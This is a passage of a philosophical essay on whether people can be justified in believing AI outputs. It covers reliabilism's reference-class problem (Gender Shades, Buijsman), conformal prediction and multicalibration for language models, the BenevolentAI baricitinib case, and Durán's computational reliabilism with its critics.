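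All three solutions avoid the collapse, but they tell us little about the face classifier because none of them distinguishes lighter faces from darker ones. A user who simply accepts the program's answers goes through the same mental steps for every photograph. Her evidence is always that the program gave the answer, and most people would say that she believes it because the computer told her. Comesaña's rule does distinguish between the two answers. IBM's program was right 85% of the time when it answered "man" and 92% of the time when it answered "woman".

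One could object that the program is part of the process, so a factor that affects how the program works should count as a parameter too. Underexposure in a photograph might then be a parameter, as dim light is for human sight. This seems reasonable, but it requires knowing how the program works internally, which users rarely do.

Comesaña's rule can also produce a narrower type if the user learns more. Someone who has read *Gender Shades* and knows the person's skin type has different evidence from someone who knows only the program's answer. She should plausibly trust some of its answers less. But someone who has not read the paper relies on the same program for the same face, and an externalist theory such as reliabilism should be able to account for the program's weakness whether or not the user has heard of it.

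### Counting fewer cases

Stefan Buijsman (2023) proposed leaving the type broad and restricting the range of evaluation instead. Grote, Genin and Sullivan summarise his proposal in *Reliability in Machine Learning* as saying that it is enough for a process to be reliable in a local range of circumstances, provided the range is large enough to rule out accidental success.

Buijsman starts from the claim that almost every AI classifier is unreliable over all possible inputs. Most possible images are meaningless static, which an image classifier will usually still label as some object. It can also mislabel realistic images. Michael Alcorn and colleagues (2019) rotated vehicles in front of an image classifier and found that it misclassified 97% of the possible poses. It labelled an overturned school bus a snowplough. Yet people can surely form justified beliefs by using such programs on ordinary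 photographs. If they can, and if narrower types lead to collapse, then most possible inputs must be left out when measuring reliability.

A reliabilist could resist Buijsman's argument by counting only the inputs that people actually give the program, since hardly anyone asks it about static or overturned buses. *Gender Shades* provides a better argument for Buijsman, because people do photograph darker-skinned women. A count over actual uses includes everyone, so it gives an average reliability that is too low for some users' photographs and too high for others'.

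His range includes only inputs similar to the actual one, so the program's answer about a photograph of a lighter-skinned man is judged mainly by its success with similar faces. The range is also limited to cases with similar contents. If the program has said that a picture contains a hammer, the relevant cases are those in which it says "hammer" and those in which it should have said so. This matters because image classifiers are much better at recognising some things, such as teapots and cats, than others, such as screens and printers.

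The idea behind the restriction on contents is right, but the restriction counts some irrelevant failures. A program might recognise only half of all hammers but never output "hammer" when there isn't one. It would succeed half the time over Buijsman's range, yet whenever it output "hammer", its user would have excellent reason to believe that there was one. Someone who has been given an answer needs to know how often the system is right when it gives that answer. The missed hammers matter to someone who infers that there is no hammer because the program hasn't reported one.

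Finally, Buijsman requires that the reliability not be accidental. In his view, a program that has learned from many similar faces meets this condition because its training explains its success. He supposes that this is why the programs in *Gender Shades* did well on white men. He may be right, but the companies did not describe their training data, and Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men.

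### Normal conditions and yellow barns

Buijsman's proposal is close to one by Peter Graham (2012), who holds that a process must be reliable in normal conditions, meaning those in which it acquired its function. Human sight acquired its function in ordinary surroundings, so its failures in a world run by a deceiving demon do not count against it.

Buijsman doubts that this works for AI. If the training data determine what is normal, the conditions may leave out ordinary cases that the developers overlooked, such as a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it. The developers' intentions are no better as a guide, since they may be too ambitious or too modest. The makers of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, were surprised by how many tasks it could do, but their surprise did not make its answers on those tasks less trustworthy. The everyday sense of "normal" doesn't solve the problem either.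 Nearly all the faces in *Gender Shades* are normal in that sense, so measuring reliability over normal faces gives roughly the overall average again.

David Henderson and Terry Horgan (2006) object to local evaluation in general. They imagine a district full of fake barns, like the one Goldman's Henry drives through, except that all the yellow buildings there are real barns. Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday. It was yellow, and she now believes every yellow building is a barn. Athena has long experience of barns and recognises them by their general appearance, so the fakes deceive her. In this district Fortuna is always right about yellow buildings and Athena is often wrong about barns. Yet Athena seems to be the one with justified beliefs. Henderson and Horgan conclude that a process must be reliable over a very wide range of possible situations.

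Buijsman's reply about Fortuna is convincing. Her success is an accident, because nothing in her experience fitted her method to this district. Besides, his range is a set of inputs similar to the one she has, not a geographical area. A yellow house somewhere else would be only slightly different, and she would mistake it for a barn.

Athena's case is harder. Buijsman says she remains justified if the district is small, because most of the similar cases lie outside it. If the district is large and varied enough to fill the range, she loses her justification, though nobody could blame her for her beliefs. Many people will find this hard to accept, since Athena has the same experience and view of the barn in both versions. Goldman held that the fakes deprive Henry of knowledge but not of justification.

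### What remains open

Buijsman does not specify how wide the range should be. It must be wide enough to rule out the person who multiplies by adding, whose method fails for 2 times 3 and 3 times 3, but narrow enough to separate the faces a program handles well from those it handles badly. Many ranges satisfy both conditions, and they can give different success rates for the same photograph.

How "similar" is defined matters just as much. Buijsman suggests using a distance measure from computer science, such as one that adds up the differences between two inputs after adjusting for how much each feature usually varies. A difference of 20 in yearly income should count for much less than a difference of 20 in age. But someone still has to choose the features. An audit found large differences between skin types, so skin type seems an obvious choice for faces, but if the real cause was face shape,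 a range based on skin type would group some faces wrongly. Choosing features by their effect on success would risk repeating Beebe's mistake.

He also leaves a full account of "non-accidental" to later work. Training on similar cases is a good sign but not enough, since the Covid-19 networks were also trained on similar cases and still relied on letters printed on the X-rays.

The range also needs limits in time. Frise (2017) points out in *The reliability problem for reliabilism* that reliabilists seldom say which period counts. Storm forecasts are better now than they were decades ago, and a changing climate could make them worse. Even after the type has been settled, the success rate depends on whether we count all forecasts, past and future, only those made so far, or only recent ones. The problem is especially pressing for AI. Programs that predicted demand for goods did well until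 the Covid-19 pandemic, when shoppers suddenly wanted face masks and hand gel. A user who relied on the programs' earlier record in April 2020 would have been badly misled.

### Guarantees that hold on average

Statisticians have studied the gap between an average and a single case mathematically. As Grote and colleagues explain, a model's success rate on new test cases is a good estimate of its future success only if future cases come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case turns up as often as before. Even then, the estimate is an average across all those cases.

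Conformal prediction turns a model's answer into a range or set of answers that contains the truth at a chosen rate. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a doctor who wants to tell a patient how much a drug will lower her blood pressure, and to be right 95% of the time. In the simplest version, the doctor fits a model to the records of some earlier patients and sets aside the records of others, say 99 of them. She uses the model to predict the result for each of the 99, measures how far off each prediction is, and ranks the errors by size. If the 95th smallest error is 4 units and the model predicts a fall of 12 units for the new patient, the doctor tells her to expect a fall of between 8 and 16.

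This works because the new patient comes from the same population as the 99. When all 100 errors are sorted by size, hers is equally likely to be in any position, so there is a 95% chance that it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the earlier errors. This holds even for a bad model, but a bad model has larger errors, so the doctor gets a wider range.

A classifier gives a set of labels instead of a numerical range. According to *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), a single label indicates a confident prediction, several indicate uncertainty, and an empty set indicates a case too unusual to classify. A face classifier of this kind could return "man", "woman", both or neither.

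The 95% guarantee concerns coverage, the probability that the range contains the truth. Let X be the patient's features, Y the true result, C(X) the range the doctor gives, and α the permitted error rate, here 5%. Conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average:

P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

The patient would prefer coverage at her own input, x:

P(Y is in C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α

Barber and colleagues point out that a doctor's predictions can have 95% coverage on average even if she is wrong about every patient under 25. If those patients are 5% of the total and she is right about everyone else, she is right 95% of the time.

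### The impossibility result

No method can guarantee useful coverage at each input without assumptions about the population. Vladimir Vovk (2012) and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman (2014) proved that any method with such a guarantee must give ranges whose average width is infinite at almost every input, except inputs that have a positive probability of recurring exactly. Features such as weight vary continuously, so the doctor will never have seen a patient exactly like this one. Unless she assumes that similar patients respond similarly, the other patients' results do not rule out that this patient will respond entirely differently.

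Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee was possible. Suppose the doctor wants to be right 95% of the time in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude method is to be wrong about no more than 0.5% of all patients. Even if all her mistakes fell in one subgroup of 10%, she would be wrong about only 5% of it. But ranges that are right 99.5% of the time are usually much wider than ranges that are right 95% of the time. Barber and colleagues proved that, if the guarantee must hold for every such subgroup and every population, no method can do meaningfully better than this crude one.

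"Every subgroup" includes collections of patients who have nothing in common, and one of these could consist largely of patients for whom the method fails. Beebe's rule had a similar problem because it also allowed any way of dividing the cases.

Useful guarantees become possible when the subgroups are restricted. The doctor can choose subgroups in advance, such as men under 25 and men aged 25 to 35, or she can use all patients within a certain distance of the present one, if there are enough of them. Barber and colleagues gave a method for this and showed that its ranges are close to the best of their kind when the collection of subgroups is simple enough for the amount of data. The group of patients within a certain distance is much like Buijsman's range of evaluation, and the mathematics doesn't determine the distance either.

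### What the result means for a single answer

The theorem limits what anyone can guarantee from data alone, but a model could still be right 95% of the time for patients exactly like this one, even if nobody could prove it from the test results. A reliabilist, who requires only that the process be reliable, can therefore accept the theorem and still hold that the patient's belief is justified. The theorem is more of a problem for someone who thinks a test score can establish, without further assumptions, how reliable a system is in a particular case.

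It also doesn't rule out better evidence. If the chance of each result changes smoothly between similar patients, some methods approach coverage at each input as the data grow. A doctor who knows how the drug works may have good reason to assume the chance changes smoothly. Knowledge of how a model reaches its answers, such as the preeclampsia finding, could support such an assumption too.

Coverage at each input is a sensible goal for blood pressure, because two patients with the same recorded features can respond differently, but it is a stranger goal for a photograph. If a program always gives the same answer to the same photograph, its success rate on that photograph is either 100% or 0%, as with Goldman's types that have only one instance. A user can learn something new from a success rate only if it also covers other cases.

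### Confidence scores that hold within groups

Many systems give a confidence score with each answer. The score is calibrated if it matches the success rate, so that about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. Most of the scores that IBM's face classifier gave for darker-skinned women were between about 0.75 and 1, but it classified only 65.3% of these women correctly. The scores were lower than those for lighter-skinned people, which was some warning, but they were still too high.

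Multicalibration, which Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires scores to be calibrated within each of a list of groups as well as overall. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, measure how far a score f falls short of this in a group g as follows:

error(f, g) = Σ P(f = v | g) · (v − success rate in g when f = v)²

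The sum is over every value v the score can take. If every answer in a group has a score of 0.80 and 65% of them are correct, the error is 0.15², or 0.0225. To reduce these errors, a program finds the group and score with the worst mismatch, replaces that score with the observed success rate for those answers, and repeats until the error in every group is small.

The groups may overlap, which improves on the philosophers' rules. A photograph can belong to the groups "darker-skinned", "South African" and "low resolution", and nobody has to decide which is the relevant type, because the score has to be right on average for each of them. But somebody still has to list the groups, and the guarantee doesn't cover a group left off the list. Making the list longer helps only up to a point. Fedorova and colleagues note that if every case had its own group, a perfectly multicalibrated score would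 be the true probability for that case. When an answer is either right or wrong, that probability is 1 or 0, and nobody could work out such scores without already knowing which answers are right.

### Group guarantees for language models

Researchers now apply these methods to language models. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) compares two conformal methods on questions about inventions and landmarks. Both reached the target on average across the two topics, but only the method that adapts to each question came close to it within each topic.

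Ye, Pan and Li (2026) address differences in question difficulty in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*. In their method, a model produces many answers to a question, a separate checking program scores each one, and only answers whose scores pass a threshold are kept. A single threshold keeps too few answers to hard questions and too many to easy ones, so they let the threshold vary with features of the question. Coverage then stayed close to the target at each level of difficulty.

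Their method guarantees that the set contains at least one correct answer at the chosen rate. If the set has five answers, the user does not know which to believe. Even when it has only one, the guarantee does not apply to that answer separately, because the rate is calculated across sets of all sizes. Sets with one answer could be wrong more often than the target allows if larger sets are wrong less often.

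Fedorova and colleagues come closer to assessing one answer. They worked with Qwen3-8B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and first corrected its confidence scores by topic. Among answers about computer security with scores between 70% and 80%, the average score was 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were correct, so the scores seemed excellent. But only 50.0% of these answers were correct when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% when it did not.

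The topic had hidden two groups with very different success rates, just as IBM's overall score had. Compared with correcting by topic alone, adding groups based on the written reasoning reduced the average squared error of the scores by a modest 4.5% to 15.0% on four sets of questions. This gain requires features of the text to go together with mistakes, but the text need not be a true account of how the model reached its answer. For the computer security questions, a user who saw a score of about 76% would have learned much more by checking whether the written reasoning wavered between answers.

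## Baricitinib for Covid-19: one right answer from an opaque system

A face classifier gives thousands of similar answers, so people can count how many are right, but other systems answer questions that nobody has asked before. In February 2020, when Covid-19 had no proven treatment, Peter Richardson and colleagues suggested in The Lancet that doctors test baricitinib, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. They had found the drug with software made by BenevolentAI, the London company where Richardson worked. Large trials later showed that baricitinib saves lives. Juan Durán, one of the two philosophers who proposed computational reliabilism, uses the case to argue that people can justifiably believe the output of a system they cannot fully check.

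### How the software and its users found the drug

*Expert-Augmented Computational Drug Repurposing Identified Baricitinib as a Treatment for COVID-19* (Smith, Oechsle and colleagues, 2021) describes the search from the company's side. The software is built around a knowledge graph, a network that links things such as drugs, proteins and diseases by their relationships, for example that a certain drug inhibits a certain protein. The graph draws on dozens of databases, and nearly a fifth of its links come only from programs that extract relationships from scientific papers.

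In January 2020 the graph contained little about the new virus. The team used a program to extract about 40,000 links from recent papers about coronaviruses and add them to the graph. To check the result, they searched it for the human proteins with the most links to the virus. The top result was ACE2, which scientists already suspected the virus used to enter cells.

The team then mapped 2,286 interactions between 556 human proteins that the graph associated with the virus. An algorithm divided the map into 16 clusters, and the researchers examined what the clusters did in the body. They rebuilt the map three times as their ideas developed. The final version contained many proteins involved in immune signals, which can become so strong in severe Covid-19 that they damage the lungs. It also contained more than half of the 145 proteins involved in a common form of endocytosis, the process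 by which a cell folds its outer membrane around something and draws it inside. Many viruses enter cells this way.

The protein AAK1 helps control endocytosis, so a drug that inhibits AAK1 might keep the virus out of cells. Richardson's team picked baricitinib from 378 AAK1 inhibitors, according to *Research progress on repositioning drugs and specific therapeutic drugs for SARS-CoV-2*. Two cancer drugs, sunitinib and erlotinib, were also candidates, but *Knowledge Graphs for COVID-19* notes that patients would struggle to tolerate the doses needed. Baricitinib had acceptable side effects. Doctors already used it for arthritis because it blocks JAK1 and JAK2, two proteins that pass on inflammatory signals, so it might also calm the immune system.

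The answer therefore came from both software and people. The graph combined facts from more papers than anyone could read, but biologists chose the questions, decided which clusters mattered and weighed the side effects.

### What the trials found

Three large trials assigned hospital patients at random to receive baricitinib or not.

| Trial | Patients | Treatment both groups received | Deaths within 28 days with baricitinib | Deaths within 28 days without it |
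|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTT-2 | 1,033 | Remdesivir, an antiviral drug | 5.1% | 7.8% |
| COV-BARRIER | 1,525 | Usual care, mostly including steroids | 8% | 13% |
| RECOVERY | 8,156 | Usual care, mostly including steroids | 12% | 14% |

ACTT-2, an American government trial, mainly measured how quickly patients recovered. The median recovery time was 7 days with baricitinib and 8 without. Among patients who needed high-flow oxygen or a ventilation mask, it was 10 days with the drug and 18 without. The difference in deaths was small enough to be due to chance. *Current Status of Baricitinib as a Repurposed Therapy for COVID-19*, a 2021 review, concluded that ACTT-2 supported the drug only for some patients and only together with remdesivir.

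In COV-BARRIER, 27.8% of patients given baricitinib died or came to need more help with breathing, compared with 30.5% of those given a placebo. That difference could be due to chance, so the trial missed its main goal, but clearly fewer patients died in the baricitinib group. The British RECOVERY trial, which was much larger and had no placebo, found a smaller reduction in deaths. Its investigators then combined their results with those of eight other trials of baricitinib and similar drugs, and found the drugs reduced deaths by about a fifth.

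These trials show that baricitinib works, but not that it works by keeping the virus out of cells, which was the original part of the proposal. Measurements in *Mechanism of baricitinib supports artificial intelligence-predicted testing in COVID-19 patients* (Stebbing and colleagues, 2020) show that baricitinib binds strongly to AAK1, but that tofacitinib, another arthritis drug that blocks JAK proteins, does not. Yet tofacitinib also helped in STOP-COVID, a Brazilian trial with 289 hospital patients, where 18% of those on tofacitinib died or developed respiratory failure, compared with 29% of those on a placebo.

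Calming the immune system may therefore be enough to explain baricitinib's success. If so, the researchers were right about the drug but partly wrong about why it would help. Their answer still would not have been luck, because they had also been looking for a drug that reduces inflammation.

### One success and several other proposals

To judge how reliable the software and its users are, we would need to know how their other proposals fared. *Knowledge Graphs for COVID-19* describes a second search, for approved drugs that might act against both the virus and the inflammation. It produced baricitinib, fedratinib and ruxolitinib, and the researchers preferred baricitinib. Ruxolitinib was later tested in RUXCOVID, a trial with 432 hospital patients. In both the ruxolitinib group and the placebo group, 12% died, needed a ventilator or went into intensive care.

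The company has also had failures with other diseases. In 2023 it announced trial results for BEN-2293, an eczema ointment it had developed with its software. The ointment was safe but did not relieve itching or inflammation.

One success and two failures are too few to estimate a success rate, especially since trials cover only the proposals that somebody thought worth the expense. A list of candidates can also mean little. Smith and colleagues report that a rival group used a knowledge graph to identify 41 approved drugs that might treat Covid-19. Of these, steroids had shown some benefit by 2021 and hydroxychloroquine generally had not. As far as Smith and colleagues knew, nobody had tested the others in randomised trials.

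### What people could justifiably believe before the trials

In the spring of 2020, a doctor who had read the proposal might have believed that baricitinib was worth testing, or that it would help patients. The second belief needs much more evidence than the first. Suppose that one in ten drugs proposed this way works. A doctor who believes that each of them will help patients is wrong nine times out of ten, so a reliabilist cannot call those beliefs justified. But a doctor who tests all ten will find a treatment, which in a pandemic could easily be worth running ten trials.

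The belief that baricitinib was worth testing was justified, because its safety record was known, it had a plausible way of working, and the need was urgent. But there was not yet enough evidence to justify believing that it would help patients. *Associations between immune-suppressive and stimulating drugs and novel COVID-19*, a review of the evidence up to March 2020, could cite only the suggestion by Richardson and colleagues. By July there was slightly more evidence. In *Can artificial intelligence identify effective COVID‐19 therapies?*, Schultz, Vera and Sinclair (2020) discussed experiments on infected liver organoids (tiny pieces of liver tissue grown in a laboratory) and four patients who had improved on the drug. However, there was no comparison group, so the patients might have recovered anyway.

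A reliabilist could try to defend the stronger belief by using a narrower process type. The baricitinib proposal had also survived expert scrutiny, and the drug had a known effect on inflammation. Such proposals presumably succeed more often than the average candidate, but nobody had measured how much more often. *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing*, a 2026 review, likewise treats the software's result as a reason to give baricitinib priority for testing, and holds that further progress depended on independent laboratory and clinical evidence.

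Anyone who was sure in February 2020 that baricitinib would work was right, but did not have enough evidence to be sure.

### Opacity and computational reliabilism

Durán is interested in the case because nobody could check everything the software did, which made it opaque. The philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) gave the usual definition. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process", meaning the steps that affect whether the result is correct.

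Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, distinguish two ways a person can fail to follow a computation's steps. She may have no access to them, perhaps because the computer discards them too quickly, or she may have access but be unable to survey them because checking them all would take too long. Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque if human limits make it impossible to know all the relevant steps, and he thinks most computational science is opaque in this sense.

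BenevolentAI's software is opaque in this sense even though parts of it are easy to follow. Its users could see the path from baricitinib to AAK1 to endocytosis. They had not checked each of the 40,000 new links, or whether a program had missed links that would have pointed to a better drug.

Durán and Formanek deny that a person must check every step of a computation to be justified in believing its result. If that were required, hardly anyone could justifiably believe the results of a large computation. Their principle, adapted from Goldman's, is that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable computer simulation. They have in mind programs that imitate something in the world, such as the weather or an epidemic, but they say much of the account also applies to other uses of computers.

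They then give four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. The first is verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements.

The second is robustness analysis, which tests whether models built on different assumptions agree. Durán and Formanek cite a study by Marco Ajelli and colleagues, who simulated an epidemic in Italy with two programs. One followed individual people, and the other followed whole populations connected by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the share of the population infected was 5% to 10% larger in the second. Their agreement is a reason to trust the predicted timing, though a weaker one if both programs share a mistaken assumption.

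Another source is the history of the techniques used, including their failures. The last is expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider weak by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to algorithms in general, including machine learning. He now uses the term "reliability indicators" for evidence from outside a system's inner workings that the system is reliable, and he sorts these indicators into three types. Technical indicators concern how well the algorithm performs, scientific indicators concern how well it incorporates established theories and expertise, and social indicators concern how researchers and the public debate, test and accept its results.

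### What the indicators say about baricitinib

Durán's technical evidence for BenevolentAI's software is that it uses best-first search, a standard method of finding promising paths through a network, which has a good record. This is weak support for baricitinib, because a search method can work perfectly and still find a path made of false links. Durán does not give the success rate of the software's earlier proposals, which would be the most relevant technical evidence.

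The scientific indicators are more favourable. The graph contained established knowledge about drugs, genes and disease, and biologists guided the search. Durán compares the real system with an imaginary one, BenevolentAI\*, which proposes a drug by analysing data without using any accepted biological model. He says nobody would be justified in believing the imaginary system's proposal until researchers had connected it with what they knew about Covid-19 and run some trials. He considers the real system's output better justified from the start.

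He supports this with a system that had high accuracy but no such knowledge. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 photographs of faces to tell convicted or wanted criminals from other people, and reported about 95% accuracy. Durán argues that this gives no justification for calling anyone a criminal, because the network had no connection to any theory of crime. A simpler objection, from process reliabilism, is that the figure measures success on one collection of photographs. Such success can carry over badly to other collections, as it did for the networks that detected Covid-19 from letters on X-rays. Durán also doubts that the accuracy would hold in a larger and more varied collection.

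Even so, scientific knowledge contributes something that accuracy alone does not. If a drug has a known effect on inflammation, and inflammation is killing patients, there is a reason to expect the drug to work even though nobody has tested it in that case. A new disease requires this kind of evidence because there is no earlier success rate for it.

The social indicators include debate among scientists. Ennio Favalli and colleagues warned in 2020 that blocking JAK proteins could also weaken interferon, one of the body's defences against viruses, and leave some patients open to herpes infections. Richardson's team largely accepted the concern, and research on the drug continued. In later trials of hospital patients, baricitinib was about as safe as usual care alone, according to *Oral antiviral treatments for COVID-19*.

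Durán also counts clinical trials among the social indicators, which is a problem for his use of the case. The trials are evidence about baricitinib, and only indirectly about the software. After RECOVERY, a doctor would have the same reason to prescribe the drug if Richardson had thought of it without the software. The strongest evidence for the answer therefore makes the reliability of its source irrelevant. On their own, the other indicators supported testing the drug but not believing that it worked.

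Durán could reply that the process includes the trials, so the whole sequence of search, debate and testing is reliable. That is true, but a sequence that ends with a large randomised trial would be reliable even if it began with guesses. The software's better guesses would only make it faster. The case is better evidence that such systems are useful than that people are justified in believing their answers without checking them.

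### Whether outside evidence is enough

According to computational reliabilism, people can be justified in believing a system's results without knowing its inner workings. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, doubts that the theory can support this. He argues that an artefact's internal features are indispensable to its reliability, and that opacity also affects what people can know about its errors. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) restate his point in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, saying that people need some basic information about the inside of a system to know where its errors might come from and what they might be like.

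Durán replies that the indicators do not depend on showing how the algorithm computed its result. But his scientific indicators seem to require some knowledge of what the system contains. BenevolentAI and BenevolentAI\* propose the same drug, so to prefer the first, someone has to know that it contains biological knowledge and the second does not.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Knowing a system's design is much easier than tracing every step that led to one output. Durán and Formanek only need to deny that people must check every step, and Alvarado's objection does not show that people must. It does undermine the stronger claim that people never need to know anything about how a system works inside.

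Alvarado also asks how an indicator justifies trusting a particular result. Durán and Formanek require each source of evidence to be reliable itself, so a test of a simulation needs its own support, perhaps from mathematics or measurement. They admit they cannot say where this chain of support ends. For baricitinib, it ended with a count of patients who lived and died, but most outputs are never tested this way.

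People rely on thermometers and on experts without checking every step. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that relying on deep learning, which uses large neural networks trained on data, fits neither model. Some instruments are reliable because of a physical process. For example, radiation passing through a Geiger counter causes an electric charge, whatever anyone believes about it. Others, such as simulations, carry out a procedure whose principles people know. A trained network has no such physical connection to its subject, and nobody can state the general principles it has learned.

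Experts are reliable in a different way, because they have reasons that others can examine. A physicist may believe a theorem because a respected mathematician has proved it, without being able to follow the proof. But this is proper only if there is a good proof and somebody can check it. Duede argues that even if a network had reasons, nobody could assess them because the network is opaque.

He also does not think a good record on test data is enough. Networks that do equally well in tests can behave very differently in use, and unusual cases can be more common than the test data suggest. He still believes scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but thinks the justification is of a new kind and may come from experiments on the networks themselves.

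Duede's own examples weaken the contrast between networks and instruments. People used lenses and mercury thermometers long before they could explain them, because they had learned by experience when these worked. Researchers can learn this about a network too, but it is more difficult because a network can fail in many more ways than a thermometer, and for reasons that are harder to guess.

BenevolentAI's software is also a poor example of the systems that worry Duede. It worked more like a literature search, in that its suggestions could be traced to particular papers. One claim in baricitinib's favour was that it binds to AAK1. Stebbing and colleagues tested this in a laboratory and found that it binds to AAK1 almost as strongly as to JAK1. If a neural network had produced only the drug's name, they would have had no such claim to test.

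### One serious error in a good record

Humphreys came to think that counting correct answers is the wrong way to judge a system. Suppose a program that identifies suspects from photographs is nearly always right, but once identifies an innocent person as a murderer. One mistake in thousands barely changes the success rate, but Humphreys holds that a mistake can be serious enough to make us stop regarding the program as reliable.

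*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) answers that a serious error should prompt people to find out which reliability indicator failed. If the error was a random malfunction, it will probably not recur when the system is run again under similar conditions, and people can attribute it to bad luck. If it does recur, it is probably systematic.

His response to a systematic error depends on its cause. A program that recognises uncovered faces may fail when people wear masks. Users should then suspend their trust until people stop wearing masks or somebody improves the program. If people trusted a program because of the wrong indicator, as with Wu and Zhang's network, they should replace the indicator.

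Sometimes nobody has thought of the relevant indicator. NarxCare, an American program that looks for signs of drug misuse, wrongly flagged a patient because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Durán proposes that experts examine critical outputs and, where necessary, overrule the usual assessment of the system. He accepts that checking every output would defeat the purpose of the program.

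The advice is sensible, but it mostly concerns what to do after an error, so it does not settle whether Humphreys is right that seriousness affects reliability. Durán's example of the Ariane 5 rocket suggests that Humphreys is wrong. In 1996 the rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its software had worked well on the slower Ariane 4, but the value for Ariane 5's sideways speed was too large for the space the software had to store it.

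This one failure was a good reason to stop trusting the software, because its cause would have been present on any similar Ariane 5 flight. The software's success rate on such flights was close to zero, however many times it had worked on Ariane 4. If a stray particle from space had caused the failure, the explosion would have been just as serious, but it would have given much less reason to expect a failure on the next flight. An error counts against a system's reliability because it is evidence about other cases.

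The seriousness of an error also affects how reliable a system has to be before anyone should act on its answers. A program that is right 99.9% of the time may be reliable enough to sort holiday photographs but not to identify murderers. This difference is much of what makes Humphreys's example persuasive.

Durán adds that demanding a record without serious errors would rule out every method people have. He also argues that baricitinib's danger to patients with weak immune systems does not make the software unreliable for everyone else. This seems right, although the danger is not clearly an error. The software's users had proposed a trial of the drug without claiming that it was safe for every patient.

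### The user, the stakes and the certificate

Schmidt and Blatt accept the basic idea of computational reliabilism but disagree about which process has to be reliable. A program may give correct outputs, but a belief forms only when a person reads an output and draws a conclusion, so the process has to include the person.

Their main example is KIARA, a German project developing a robot to explore places such as a suspected bomb laboratory. The robot's screen may label an object "door, 100%". A newcomer will conclude that the object is certainly a door, but a developer knows that the percentage is only the program's confidence score and may be more cautious. The robot also maps radiation, but the map is designed for radiation from solid objects. A police officer who does not know this may take an empty map to mean that a contaminated room is safe. The same output can lead to a justified belief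 in one user and an unjustified belief in another.

A specialist who read that software had identified baricitinib as a possible treatment for Covid-19 would have understood that most possible treatments fail, but someone without that background could easily have taken the news as the announcement of a cure.

Goldman left vague how reliable a process has to be, and Schmidt and Blatt also argue that this threshold rises with the moral stakes. In a well-known example they use, someone remembers on a Friday that the bank is open on Saturdays and decides to pay in a cheque the next day. If a delay would mean only a small fine, people are inclined to say that the person knows the bank will be open. If a delay would be disastrous, they are inclined to say that the person does not yet know and should check first.

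Other philosophers hold that the stakes change only what a person should do, and that knowledge and justification depend on the evidence alone. The dispute makes little difference to someone using an AI system. On either view, a police officer needs better evidence before entering a room that may be radioactive than before entering an ordinary one. The evidence-only view has the advantage of explaining why two people with the same evidence seem equally well informed, even if only one has something to lose. It also fits the baricitinib case, where the same evidence justified a carefully monitored trial but not routine treatment.

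Because most users cannot assess a system themselves, Schmidt and Blatt want independent institutions to certify the system and the training of its users. Developers would have to give these certifiers a "construction model" that describes the system's main parts, how they work together, what problems the developers expect and what they have done about them. This would answer much of Alvarado's concern, since somebody would know the design even if the user did not.

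Medicine already has institutions of this kind. After ACTT-2, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised baricitinib for emergency use, so doctors could rely on the FDA's judgement without studying the trial. But the FDA had assessed the drug, a single output of BenevolentAI's software, whereas a certificate for a diagnostic program would cover thousands of future outputs that no certifier had seen. The certificate would give users good reason to trust the program in general, but its value for one patient would depend on the range of cases in which the certifier had measured the program's success.

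### Norman and the need for reasons

A certificate also gives the user evidence that the source is reliable, which BonJour's clairvoyant Norman lacks. Suppose a doctor finds an unlabelled program on a hospital computer, types in her patient's symptoms, and believes the diagnosis. The program is excellent, but she does not know who made it or whether anyone has tested it, so she is in Norman's position.

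The simple form of Goldman's principle, extended to computers, implies that her belief is justified, though most people would say that she has been reckless. Durán and Formanek want to avoid this implication and to explain why scientists spend so much effort on testing their programs. If reliability alone were enough, the tests would add nothing to the justification.

In their solution, a researcher can justifiably believe a result because a reliable computation produced it, without following the computation. But if she claims that the computation, or a method of testing it, is reliable, she has to give reasons. Durán writes in an unpublished manuscript, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, that process reliabilism starts by assuming a process is reliable, while computational reliabilism tries to find out whether it is.

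Schmidt and Blatt call the resulting theory a hybrid because it requires both that the system be reliable and that people have reasons to think so. Two cases show how it differs from simple reliabilism and internalism. In one, the doctor has the excellent unlabelled program. In the other, a user has a poor program with an official certificate and impressive but falsified test results. A simple reliabilist says that only the doctor's belief is justified, while an internalist says that only the other user's is. On the hybrid theory, neither belief is fully justified.

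This is still reliabilism if the reasons are only what a responsible person needs before deciding to use a system. If they are part of what makes the belief justified, reliability alone is not enough, and the theory contradicts Goldman's central claim. Durán and Formanek do not clearly choose between these views. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán says that a person is justified in believing an output "if and only if" a reliable algorithm produced it. He requires that the algorithm's makers and maintainers have used reliability indicators, but his definition does not say that the user must know about them. The first doctor's belief would therefore count as justified, contrary to the purpose of the second step.

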